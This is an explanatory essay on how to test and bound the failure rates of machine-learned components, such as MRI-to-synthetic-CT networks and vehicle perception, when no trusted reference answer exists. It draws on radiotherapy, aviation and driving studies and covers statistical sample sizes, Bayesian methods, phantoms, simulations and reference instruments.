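# Assuring learned components in safety-critical systems when no trusted reference exists

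## What a trusted reference is and why one may be missing

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as a radiotherapy machine, an aircraft's flight controls or a car that steers itself. Engineers used to write all the software in such systems as explicit rules. Many systems now contain a learned component, which is a stage whose behaviour developers fitted to data rather than wrote as rules. For example, to build a network that finds lane markings in a car's camera images, developers collect images in which people have marked the lines, then adjust the network's parameters until its output matches the marks.

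A learned component seldom acts on the world directly. It is usually part of a pipeline, a chain of learned and conventional stages that an input passes through before it has a physical effect. In the car, the pipeline runs from the camera through the lane network and a steering controller to the wheels.

Testers ordinarily validate any such stage by comparing its outputs with a trusted reference, which is a source of answers whose error is known and small compared with the error they are looking for. For a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead, the reference can be a surveyed distance on a test track. If the survey is accurate to a centimetre and the tester is looking for errors of half a metre, a disagreement that large comes from the network. The same survey could not reveal errors of a few millimetres, so whether a reference can be trusted depends on what it is used to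 test.

### From MRI scan to radiation dose

The running example is radiotherapy. To plan a treatment, a hospital has to know where the tumour and nearby organs are, and how strongly the tissue in each beam's path will weaken the beam. Planners traditionally use a CT scan to work out the weakening because, as *How bone mis-segmentation affects MRI-based sCT dosimetry in head and neck radiotherapy* explains, CT intensities are directly linked to electron density, which is needed to calculate the dose. MRI shows soft tissue far better, but its signal reflects proton density and magnetic relaxation, which have no direct relation to electron density. Many patients therefore have both scans, and staff align the two images. *Application of synthetic computed tomography based on a deep learning model* puts the uncertainty of that alignment at up to 5 mm.

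A synthetic CT is a CT-like image computed from an MRI scan, and it lets the hospital calculate the dose without taking a CT. The pipeline has four stages. First, the scanner produces the MRI. Second, a network, which is the learned component, converts the MRI into a synthetic CT. Each small volume of tissue in the synthetic CT has a value in Hounsfield units, a scale that puts air at −1000, water at 0 and bone in the hundreds or higher. Third, planning software uses a look-up table to convert those values into electron densities and computes the dose that a given beam arrangement would deposit. The planner adjusts the beams until the tumour receives the prescribed dose. Finally, a linear accelerator delivers the plan.

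An error in the density map reaches the patient through the planner's adjustments. If the synthetic CT shows soft tissue where the patient has thick bone, the software underestimates how much the bone weakens the beam and predicts too high a dose in the tumour. The planner sets the beam output using that prediction, so the tumour gets less than the doctor prescribed. If the synthetic CT shows bone in place of air, the predicted dose is too low and the tumour gets more than prescribed. The shape of the dose also changes close to the cavity. Lee, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic CT artifacts in MR-only brain radiotherapy*, recalculated clinical plans at Ohio State University on synthetic CTs and found cases in which air cavities near the sinuses appeared as bone. The lines of equal dose shifted, and the calculated coverage of the target fell. Their software was atlas-based (it classified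 tissue partly by its position in a stored map of normal anatomy) and not a trained network, but the later stages work the same way whichever method is used to produce the density map.

The resulting dose errors can be small even when the map is badly wrong. In *Clinical implementation of patient-specific quality assurance for synthetic computed tomography*, Nella, Tanadini-Lang and Dal Bello (2025) replaced everything inside the patient's outline with water, and the mean dose to brain targets changed by no more than 4%. They work to a limit of 2%, and the proposal behind that limit assumes that a dose calculated on a real CT is off by about 1%. A CT is therefore a poor reference for a dose error of 1%, though it works well for one of 5%.

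### Weaker sources, and how to grade them

Without a trusted reference, a tester may still have a partial reference, a source of answers trusted only for some cases, conditions or aspects of the output. One example is a phantom, an artificial head that staff can scan in both machines. The CT of the phantom is a sound reference for the phantom, but Axer, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom benchmarking for quality assurance of synthetic computed tomography*, point out that developers train synthetic CT software mainly on patients, so its performance on a phantom may not carry over to people.

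A proxy check measures something that is expected to go wrong when the output is wrong, rather than measuring correctness directly. For example, planners can lay the MRI over the synthetic CT and see whether the outlines of the body coincide. A mismatch indicates a problem, but the bones inside may be wrong even when the outlines match.

Any such check makes mistakes, which are measured by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the check flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. Suppose a hospital has 100 synthetic CTs, of which 10 are faulty, and a check flags 8 of the faulty ones and 9 of the 90 good ones. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. More than half of its alarms (9 out of 17) are still false, because faulty images are rare. The hospital can calculate sensitivity and specificity only if it knows which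 images are faulty, so if it has no trusted reference for the component, it has none for the check either.

Commissioning is the set of tests a user runs on site, before routine use, to establish that a system is fit for its intended use there. *Clinical implementation of a commercial synthetic computed tomography solution for radiotherapy treatment* (Emin, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) reports how Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm commissioned a commercial product retrospectively and then validated it prospectively, comparing doses in patients with glioblastoma, a brain tumour. The manufacturer's own tests cannot replace this work. *Current and future developments of synthetic computed tomography generation for radiotherapy* (van Elmpt, Taasti and Redalen, 2023) cites a four-centre study in which a synthetic CT model did poorly on scans from a centre that had contributed no training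 data.

### How a reference comes to be missing

Sometimes nobody has defined the true state precisely enough to label it. Suppose a lane-keeping system must work whenever the lane markings are perceivable. To test this, someone has to label whether the markings are perceivable in each second of video. If a worn line shows faintly through rain, the label depends on who is supposed to perceive it, from what distance and for how much of the second. If the requirement does not specify these, no instrument can determine the label. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) gives another example, in which a network must name the most salient object in a photograph of a bucket of oranges. "Bucket" and "oranges" are both defensible. Hiring more people to label the picture does not help, but changing the definition might.

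In other cases a true answer exists, but nobody can measure it on the same subject in the same state. The bladder fills between scans, so a CT taken an hour after the MRI shows a fuller bladder and displaced neighbouring organs, and a synthetic CT that reproduced the MRI anatomy faithfully would disagree with it. In one pelvic case, Nella and colleagues found a deviation of 1.6% in the mean target dose, against a tolerance of 2%. The deviation fell to 0.2% after they deformed the CT to fit the MRI anatomy, so nearly all of the apparent error came from comparing mismatched anatomy. Deforming the CT adds an assumption, however, because the deformation is another computation that can go wrong. Bowel gas is a worse problem because it comes and goes. According to *Comparison of four synthetic CT generators for brain and prostate MR-only workflow*, one generator fills in the rectum automatically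 so that the plan does not depend on transient gas. Its image deliberately departs from the patient's anatomy, and a tester who scored it against a CT would count a design decision as a fault.

A reference can also become available only after the harm is done. If a tumour received too low a dose, the evidence may be a recurrence years later, and even that is ambiguous for a single patient, since some tumours return after a correct dose. Similarly, a driving system should recognise when it meets an object of a kind absent from its training data, but its developers can test this only with unfamiliar objects they have thought of. For an object they did not foresee, there is no reference until the system encounters it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that error rates from such tests hold only if the test objects are representative of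 those the system will meet later, which nobody can test before deployment.

A trusted reference may be missing because experts disagree. A tumour has a real extent, unlike the "most salient object" in a photograph, but its edge is often unclear on the scan, so two competent oncologists can outline it differently. If a tester uses one doctor's outlines as the reference for a network that outlines tumours, the test measures how closely the network matches that doctor. A low score may mean that the network is wrong, that the doctor is wrong, or that the two follow different habits where the edge is unclear.

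Last, the reference may exist but cost too much at the volume needed. A person can label a street scene correctly by drawing a box around each object and naming it, but someone has to do this for every image, and Seca notes that companies usually buy such labels from specialised firms at considerable expense. Rare failures raise the cost further, because if one output in a thousand is seriously wrong, a tester must label about three thousand to expect to see three. With synthetic CT, a hospital could take a real CT of every patient as a check, but then it would have no reason to compute a synthetic one. It therefore has a reference during the trial period and gives it up when it starts to rely on the component. Axer and colleagues describe the missing CT as a common limitation of current quality checks in routine MRI-only work.

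### The oracle problem

Software engineers faced this problem decades before neural networks reached hospitals. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) describes a conventional test as choosing an input, determining the expected output, running the program and comparing the two outputs. The test oracle is the mechanism that predicts the expected output and makes the comparison. Textbook testing assumes that an oracle is always available, an assumption Elaine Weyuker challenged in her 1982 paper "On Testing Non-testable Programs". She counted a program as non-testable if it has no oracle, or if determining the correct output is possible in theory but takes impractical effort. Some programs, such as a physicist's simulation, are non-testable by nature because people write them to find out something they do not know.

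The term "non-testable" is too strong, because a tester can still run such a program and catch many of its faults, but cannot confirm an output by looking up the right one. Patel and Hierons reviewed 137 papers on ways around this problem and sorted them into five families: comparing the program with another that does the same job, checking how its output changes when the input changes in a known way, stating conditions that the output must meet, training a model to predict the expected output, and applying statistical tests. All five yield fallible oracles. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes two mistakes such oracles make, the miss (a faulty program passes) and the false alarm (a correct program fails). Sensitivity and specificity measure how often these errors occur.

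The problem is harder for learned components, which lack a complete specification as well as an oracle. A physics simulation without an oracle usually still has a specification, because its equations define the right answer for every input, even when nobody can solve them by other means. According to the National Academies, a learned component's specification is a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that an input between two training inputs should get an output between their labels. This smoothness assumption is often reasonable, but the specification does not define the correct output for a given new input.

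The examples can also be wrong. Annotators leave out boxes or place them badly. Developers train some synthetic CT networks on pairs of scans that, as van Elmpt and colleagues warn, may not show the same anatomy, because the patient can change between scans. If the developers test on held-out data from the same set, the test data has the same defects, and a network that reproduces them scores well. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it is fit for its purpose. A high score on held-out examples is much closer to verification. For validation, the tester needs a source of truth outside the data set, which the trusted reference was supposed to provide.

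### Errors that look right

A crash or a blank image reveals a faulty component without any reference. Faults in learned components tend to be harder to notice, because the output still looks like the outputs in the training data. With synthetic CT, this is partly a result of the training method. Lui, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does dose calculation algorithm affect the dosimetric accuracy of synthetic CT*, tested commercial software in Hong Kong that first divides the MRI into background, bone and soft tissue, then passes the result to a generator and discriminator network. In that kind of training, the generator produces images, the discriminator classifies images as real or generated, and developers adjust the generator until the discriminator can no longer tell generated images from real ones. This directly optimises resemblance to a real CT, but a realistic image may still differ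 from what a CT of this patient would show. The MRI does not always contain enough information to determine what the CT would show, since bone and air both give little signal, as *Evaluating the Hounsfield unit assignment and dose differences* (Singhrao, Dugan and colleagues, 2023) explains.

For example, surgeons sometimes leave part of the skull open after brain surgery. Nella and colleagues include these cases in the Zurich hospital's list of patients who must have a real CT, because the synthetic CT shows the skull closed. The synthetic CT looks like an ordinary head, so nothing in the image alone would prompt a reviewer to look for a mistake. A reviewer who knows the surgical history or looks closely at the MRI can catch it.

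Nella and colleagues give this as a reason for exclusion but report no measurements of it, so it matters that others have seen related errors. Lui and colleagues used the same software version on 20 patients who had all had brain surgery. The software often rendered drill holes and metal screws as bone, and the dose calculated on the synthetic CT disagreed with the dose on the real CT at or near those spots. These errors barely showed in the averages, with the mean dose to the target differing by 0.3% or less. Agreement also depended on the dose algorithm. With an older algorithm that assumes all materials have the chemical composition of water, more than 90% of points agreed on average under every criterion. With one that distinguishes bone from soft tissue, agreement inside the target fell to 83% under the strictest criterion, 1% in dose and 1 mm in distance. Both comparisons used the same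 synthetic CTs, so the older algorithm had hidden part of their error.

Not every product fails in this way or this badly. *Performance of deep learning synthetic CTs for MR-only brain radiation therapy* reports that a network tended to draw the skull too thick at surgical sites, with no clinically significant effect on dose in the patients studied. Lerner, Medin and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical validation of a commercially available deep learning software for synthetic CT*, tested another commercial network on 20 brain patients, 14 of whom had had skull bone removed, and found results comparable to real CT in patients with and without such anomalies. Drawing a closed skull over an open one is therefore a fault of particular software on particular anatomy. All of these groups could find out how their software behaved because they had also taken a CT.

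## Setting the required accuracy and the amount of evidence

Testers need a required level of accuracy to judge a learned component against, and that level has to be derived from the harm the component's errors could cause. Developers usually report a score for the component's own output, such as the average error of a synthetic CT in Hounsfield units. That score counts an error in the path of a radiation beam the same as an error in tissue that no beam crosses, so two images with equal scores can lead to different doses.

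### From a harm to a tolerance

Errors in a synthetic CT can cause errors in the radiation dose a patient receives. Too little dose can let a tumour grow back, and too much can harm a healthy organ. The tolerance should therefore be set on the dose. Nella and colleagues in Zurich do this with a limit of 2% on the deviation in mean target dose.

Other stages also use up part of the acceptable error. A dose calculated on a real CT is already off by about 1%. Suppose a hospital can accept a 3% error from the dose calculation and the synthetic CT together. If both errors may push the dose in the same direction, they add, and the synthetic CT can contribute at most 2%. If they are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and the synthetic CT can contribute up to 2.8%, since √(1² + 2.8²) is about 3. The 2.8% limit is safe only if someone has shown that the errors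 are independent. Patient positioning and accelerator output need their own error allowances.

The hospital must also choose which dose to limit. A 2% limit on the mean dose is less strict than it sounds. Even treating the whole head as water shifted the mean by no more than 4%, and local errors inside the target hardly affected it among Lui and colleagues' patients. A hospital that worries about cold spots therefore also needs a tolerance on the dose at individual points.

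A tolerance determines whether a single case passes. The requirement also needs a maximum failure rate across cases. For example, a hospital can test the requirement that "at most 1% of brain patients may have a mean target dose that is off by more than 2%", provided it has also defined the intended operating conditions (which patients, which scanner, which software version).

### Dividing a failure rate among the stages

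*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) carries out such an allocation for an aircraft. A camera films the ground ahead of a taxiing plane, a network detects no-entry signs, a simple rule confirms or rejects each detection, and a controller warns the crew. The harm to prevent is the plane entering a closed area. The safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor because the pilot also watches for signs, and aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard, divides this allowance among the stages. The share for missed signs is 4 in 10,000 flights. An average flight meets two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 for each sign.

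The stopping distance limits how long the network has to find a sign. It must detect the sign from at most 85 m away. At 30 knots the plane covers 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds. The system examines 12 images in its detection window and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it misses the sign only if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the probability of missing the sign is the binomial sum

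P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12.

This equals 2 in 10,000 when p is 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. The 99.98% reliability required of the confirmed detection therefore translates to 90% reliability required of the network on each image.

That relief depends on the misses being independent, and Pai concedes that they are not, because successive images show nearly the same scene. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where all 12 images fail together, a network that misses 10% of images also misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the allowance. Pai says the binomial model is only for setting the requirements, and that testers must verify them on real, correlated sequences. This is sound advice, but testers also have to check the confirmed detections, because a network can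 meet the 90% figure and still fail the requirement it came from. Pai also leaves out false alarms, and says that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

The method is at an early stage. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) still listed the step from system-level measures to component-level measures among the open questions.

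### How many clean cases are enough

The failure rate p of a learned component is the probability that it is wrong on an input drawn at random from those it will receive in use. A trained network that no longer changes always gives the same output for the same input, so the randomness comes from the inputs. Bensalem and colleagues point out that, for a classifier, p is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety.

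Suppose a tester draws N independent cases and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^N. The tester can reject any p for which this probability is no larger than a chosen small number α. Setting (1 − p)^N ≤ α and taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p), which for small p is close to

N ≥ −ln(α) / p.

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate after N clean cases is about 3/N. Thirty clean cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, and claiming a rate below 1% takes 299. Lui et al. and Lerner et al. each studied 20 brain patients, and even 20 clean cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Showing that the aircraft stays within its allowance of 2 missed signs in 10,000 takes about 15,000 approaches without a miss.

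If one case fails, the tester needs about 470 cases instead of 299 to claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, a run of 299 cases without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%.

Where the requirement tolerates many failures, the tester has to estimate the failure rate instead of waiting for a test run with no failures. Pai wants to know the network's miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. He calculates that this takes 26,393 independent images, using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of errors and is therefore pessimistic. The normal approximation, which he mentions as an alternative, would reduce the count to roughly 6,800 for a miss rate near 10%.

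### Cases that come in clusters

N is the number of independent cases, but test cases are seldom all independent. Suppose a hospital has 300 synthetic CTs from 30 patients, ten from each. If the software fails on one scan because the patient has a metal plate, it will probably fail on all ten of that patient's scans. The hospital then has only 30 independent cases, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

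Survey statisticians handle the situations in between with an effective sample size, N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation of failures within a cluster. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 scans count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is a little over 5%. But a tester can estimate ρ only from failures, so a run without failures gives no estimate. The cautious choice is to count patients or drives rather than images. Failures can also be correlated across patients who share a scanner. If all 30 patients went through one scanner, the test provides little evidence about other scanners, however many patients the hospital adds.

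### What direct proof would take for a car

When the tolerable failure rate is very low, the formula requires a daunting amount of data. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled camera frames it would take to prove directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. The estimate starts with the death rate in German traffic in 2019, when 3,046 people died, or 4 for every billion kilometres driven, and multiplies or divides it by a series of factors, each with a low and a high value.

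| Assumption | Low end | High end | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | 10-fold |
| Driving per labelled frame | 10 m | 1 m | 10-fold |
| Statistical factor, −ln(α) | 3 (95% confidence) | 9.2 (99.99%) | 3-fold |
| Required improvement on humans | 10 times | 100 times | 10-fold |
| Share of the accepted risk left to perception | 1/2 | 1/10 | 5-fold |
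| Labelled frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion | 15,000-fold |

In the lowest estimate, a worker on the German minimum wage spends five minutes on each frame, which costs about €0.78 per frame. The total cost is €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's gross domestic product that year.

Most of the 15,000-fold spread comes from factors that Gottschalk and colleagues themselves mark as ad hoc, such as how much safer than humans a machine should be, and very little comes from statistics. Counting injuries instead of deaths would cut the data needed about a hundredfold, to some 15 billion frames. Skipping frames with no other road user would be another obvious way to reduce the data, but they reject it because fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have begun in scenes that a person would have called harmless.

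The estimate also assumes that a fatal error happens in a single frame. At the low end, it allows one failure in about 500 billion frames, whereas Pai's aircraft network is allowed to miss a sign in one image out of ten because its confirmation rule tolerates isolated misses. A car that tracks objects over many frames also tolerates them. Accounting for this would considerably reduce the data needed, but the tester would then have to know how often misses persist. Direct proof remains impractical for fatal accidents at the low end of the table, but the figure of 1.5 trillion is much less reliable than that conclusion.

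If two redundant perception systems fail independently, each can be allowed to fail far more often than the pair, and the number of test frames required falls from 1.5 trillion to 52 million. A correlation of only 0.01 between their failures raises that number to 37 billion, and the small networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested had much higher correlations. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as the direct test.

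Later proposals replace part of the data with an assumption. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) surveys several. In staged deployment, a few cars start under a modest safety claim, and the operator extends their use as safe driving accumulates. Another approach simulates dangerous scenes far more often than they occur on the road and corrects for this in the statistics, but how well it works depends on how closely the simulator matches real driving. A third carries evidence from one software version to the next, provided there are grounds to believe that the update did not make the software less safe.

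### The classical limit on testing

Aviation engineers met this limit with ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours, so an engineer testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from the rate at which debugging improves a program. According to the model for one experimental program, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the failure rate was low enough, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

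Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the dependability required of the most critical software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), that requirements for failure rates below 10⁻⁹ per hour had prompted the paper. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate that way.

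Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives an input only once a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. Synthetic CT software resembles this case, since a hospital may use it a few times a day but could run it on thousands of stored MRI scans within days. The remaining obstacle, as Butler and Finelli note, is that the tester must also determine whether each answer is correct. For synthetic CT, that requires a real CT of the same patient.

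### Adding what is known beforehand

Failure-free tests are rarely the only evidence, and an assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine them with earlier knowledge. The assessor expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. But specifying a complete prior requires assumptions that go well beyond what anyone knows, and when the tests show no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

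Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* by using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on that rate, which is above zero because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. Of the many priors that fit these statements, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim and reports that confidence.

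For a clean run, the worst prior places all of θ exactly at the goal and all the remaining doubt just above the claimed bound p, where a bad system has the best chance of passing by luck. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^N / [θ(1 − ε)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^N].

For 95% confidence, this gives N ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε). Zhao and colleagues apply it to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in the United States in 2013, when the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The classical formula requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than those drivers needs 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

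A hospital can use the same formula. If it wants to claim a failure rate under 1% and is 90% confident that the true rate is at most 0.1%, it needs 83 clean cases instead of 299. With 10% confidence, it needs about 570. When the goal is far below the claim, the method saves tests only if the prior confidence is above roughly one half, and at 95% the hospital would need no tests. The hospital then mainly has to justify its prior confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues base this confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on the record of similar systems. A learned component provides less of this evidence by itself, so much of the confidence has to come from the stages around it.

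The method has two further limitations. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim that the failure rate is below the engineering goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it. A single death also greatly increases the mileage required. For a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 190 million miles without a death, but 3.9 billion after one death. Under the most sceptical prior, which changes once a death has occurred, a good car would almost never have had that accident, so the accident is strong evidence that the car is not good.

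How the operator records failures also matters. Salako and Muhammad compared an assessor who knows whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed danger with one who knows only that something failed. Under one set of prior beliefs, the better-informed assessor's guaranteed confidence drops to zero and no later success restores it, while the other's recovers after a finite run of successes because the coarser record omits a reason for doubt. The better-informed assessor can also regain confidence if evidence supports a separate lower limit on how often each type of failure occurs.

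### Failures that nobody recognises

All of these counts assume that the tester recognises every failure. Without a trusted reference, the tester relies on a check that reveals only some of them. Let s be the check's sensitivity. The probability that a case fails and the check reveals it is then sp, so a run of N cases with no recognised failure has probability (1 − sp)^N. The same steps as before give

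p ≤ −ln(α) / (sN), or about 3/(sN) at 95% confidence.

With s = 0.8, 299 apparently clean cases support a bound of 1.25% instead of 1%. The bound rises to 2% with s = 0.5 and to 10% with s = 0.1, which is about what 30 cases with a perfect reference would support.

The tester seldom knows s precisely. If a check caught 8 of 10 images that the hospital knew to be faulty, the estimate is 80%, but at 95% confidence the true figure could be as low as 49%. Using that value raises the bound for 299 cases from 1.25% to about 2%. Those ten faults may also have been easier to spot than the ones that occur in use. False alarms can also lower s. A check with 90% specificity flags about 30 of 299 good cases, and if staff get used to dismissing its alarms, they will dismiss some real failures.

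In driving, a system's actions can remove the evidence of whether they were needed. If a safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, this does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. They acknowledge that the reconstruction depends on a model and that their statistics do not account for errors in the resulting labels.

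The value of s also depends on the kind of failure. A comparison of body outlines may catch nearly every misaligned image but almost none in which only the bone is wrong. For these bone errors, sN stays close to zero, so adding patients does not produce a useful bound.

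## Building a partial reference from phantoms, simulations, better instruments and experts

To find out how many bone errors a check catches, a hospital needs synthetic CTs with known bone errors. Testers who lack a trusted reference can often get such cases by building a partial one. They can make a test object, simulate a patient, run a slower calculation, borrow a better instrument, wait for the outcome or ask experts. Each source has its own errors, so when it disagrees with the component, either may be wrong.

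### Phantoms and test tracks

The maker of a phantom knows what is inside it. A radiotherapy phantom may be shaped like a head or pelvis and contain plastics of known density, air cavities and a slot for a radiation detector. Staff scan it, run the pipeline and compare the result with the specification. They can also put a detector in the slot, deliver the planned beams and measure the dose, so that one test covers every stage from the scanner to the accelerator.

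Phantoms work best for the conventional stages, which follow the same rules for plastic as for tissue. Rods at known positions show whether the scanner distorts the image, and inserts of known density show whether the table that converts Hounsfield units to density has a wrong entry. Phantoms are less useful for the learned component, which developers train mainly on patient images. A plastic that matches bone on CT need not match it on MRI, so the network may fail on the phantom and still work on patients. It may also pass only because the phantom has no metal screws, moving gas or breathing.

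The equivalent in driving is a test track with dummy pedestrians at surveyed positions. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) notes that testers can set up a specific scenario on a proving ground, but that this takes a lot of effort and the result is sometimes unrealistic, for example when they try to reproduce rain.

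### Simulated cases

In a simulation, the tester starts from the correct answer and computes the input. For synthetic CT, the tester takes a digital body in which every small volume has a known tissue type, looks up the density of each tissue, and computes the MRI that a scanner would record. For driving, a simulator can produce both the sensor data and the list of objects in the scene. The tester can also vary one feature at a time, for example by widening a gap in the skull from 1 cm to 8 cm to find the size at which the network starts to close it.

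A simulation gives an exact reference answer for the simulated body, but the input it generates may be unrealistic. Hoss and colleagues note that the complex interactions between sensor hardware and the real environment are hard to replicate, and they still regard real-world tests as pivotal. A network may fail in simulation because the image texture is unlike its training data, or pass because the simulator leaves out noise and motion that cause errors in practice. Testers can check for this by simulating real cases with known answers and comparing the component's errors on the real and simulated versions. However, this validates the simulator only for conditions where such cases exist, and testers mostly want simulation for rare conditions that lack them.

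One compromise is to alter real recordings. A tester could remove a piece of skull from a matched MRI and CT and leave the rest of both images unchanged. The edit may still look artificial, but much less of the image depends on the simulator.

Simulation also covers only the points the tester samples. Hoss and colleagues cite evidence that object-detection networks can respond very unevenly to slight changes in the input, such as in the weather. A component that gives correct results for gaps of 2 cm and 4 cm may therefore still be wrong at 3 cm.

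### A slow calculation for a fast component

Suppose the learned component is the dose calculation itself, a network that predicts within seconds the dose a set of beams would deposit. A Monte Carlo simulation can then provide a reference for every patient, because the physics is well understood. It follows simulated particles one at a time through the patient's density map, drawing each interaction at random from known probabilities and recording the energy each particle deposits. The random error of the total is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of particles, so reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes a hundred times as many particles.

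This noise matters when the tolerance is tight. If the Monte Carlo dose has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1% at each point, a perfect network would appear off by more than 1% at about a third of all points. Averaging over an organ cancels much of the noise, so the same calculation can support a stricter test of average organ doses than of doses at single points.

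A Monte Carlo result can also be wrong because its inputs are wrong. If a synthetic CT shows soft tissue in place of bone, the program accurately computes the dose for anatomy that differs from the patient's. The program also needs a description of the beam, which staff fit to measurements of their accelerator. If that description is wrong and the network's developers trained it on Monte Carlo results that used the same description, both methods make the same error and their results agree. A detector in a phantom can reveal this error because it measures the dose without using the description.

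### Better instruments and later data

A tester cannot calculate exactly where the other cars were. Hoss and colleagues reserve "ground truth" for a perfect description of the scene and use "reference" for data from a perception system superior to the one under test. They review several ways of getting reference data.

| Source of the reference | Where it is useful | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
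| People label the car's own recordings | Testing what software could have inferred from the sensor data | Objects hidden from the car, and faults in the sensors |
| Extra sensors on the car | Testing the car's sensors and where they are mounted | Hidden objects |
| Satellite receivers on other road users | Positions to within a few centimetres | Everyone without a receiver, and places near buildings, trees or tunnels |
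| Drones and helicopters | Dense traffic in which vehicles hide one another | Whatever is under treetops or bridges |
| Sensors on buildings and gantries | Traffic across a wide area | Roads without such equipment |

Labelling the car's own recordings is perhaps the most common method. Human labellers usually have help from software that can use both earlier and later frames. If a shape at the kerb becomes a recognisable pedestrian two seconds later, the software can correct the earlier frames, which the car could not do while driving. Extra sensors are less useful for self-driving cars than for driver assistance, because a self-driving car often already carries the best sensors available. Receivers worn by pedestrians can also distort the measurement, since a pedestrian wearing one as a backpack looks different to the car's sensors.

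A better instrument still has to measure the same moment and place as the component being tested. If a drone's clock and a car's clock differ by 50 milliseconds, a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s appears 1.5 m out of position. A tester looking for errors of half a metre would find one in every frame because of the clock difference alone.

Rare mistakes in the reference become important in large tests. Suppose the reference is wrong in one frame in 10,000 and the component in one in a million. About 99% of the disagreements are then errors in the reference, and someone has to review them all to find the component's few errors. Hoss and colleagues also describe a cheaper scheme that compares whether each of the car's own sensor systems detects an object and uses the majority result as the reference for the one that disagrees. It could cover billions of kilometres without human labelling, but they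 found no published implementation on real vehicle data. It would also miss any object that most of the sensor systems overlook.

### A CT deformed to match the MRI

For synthetic CT, the better instrument is a CT scanner, and researchers often deform the CT to fit the MRI anatomy, as Nella and colleagues did in their pelvic case. In *Synthetic Computed Tomography generation using deep-learning for female pelvic radiotherapy planning*, Tulip, Andersson and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 28 female pelvis datasets, used 2 more for validation, and tested it on 10 other patients. The median time between scans was 18 hours and 43 minutes, and the longest was nearly six days.

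They planned each treatment on the deformed CT and recalculated the same plan on the synthetic CT. Their main measure was D98%, the dose that at least 98% of the target receives, which would fall if part of the target were underdosed. It differed by 0.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. They also compared the doses point by point with gamma analysis. A point passes at 1%/1 mm if the other dose distribution contains a point at distance Δr, with a dose difference ΔD, for which

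√[(Δr / 1 mm)² + (ΔD / 1%)²] ≤ 1.

On average 90.4% of points passed. In the worst patient the figure was 79.8%.

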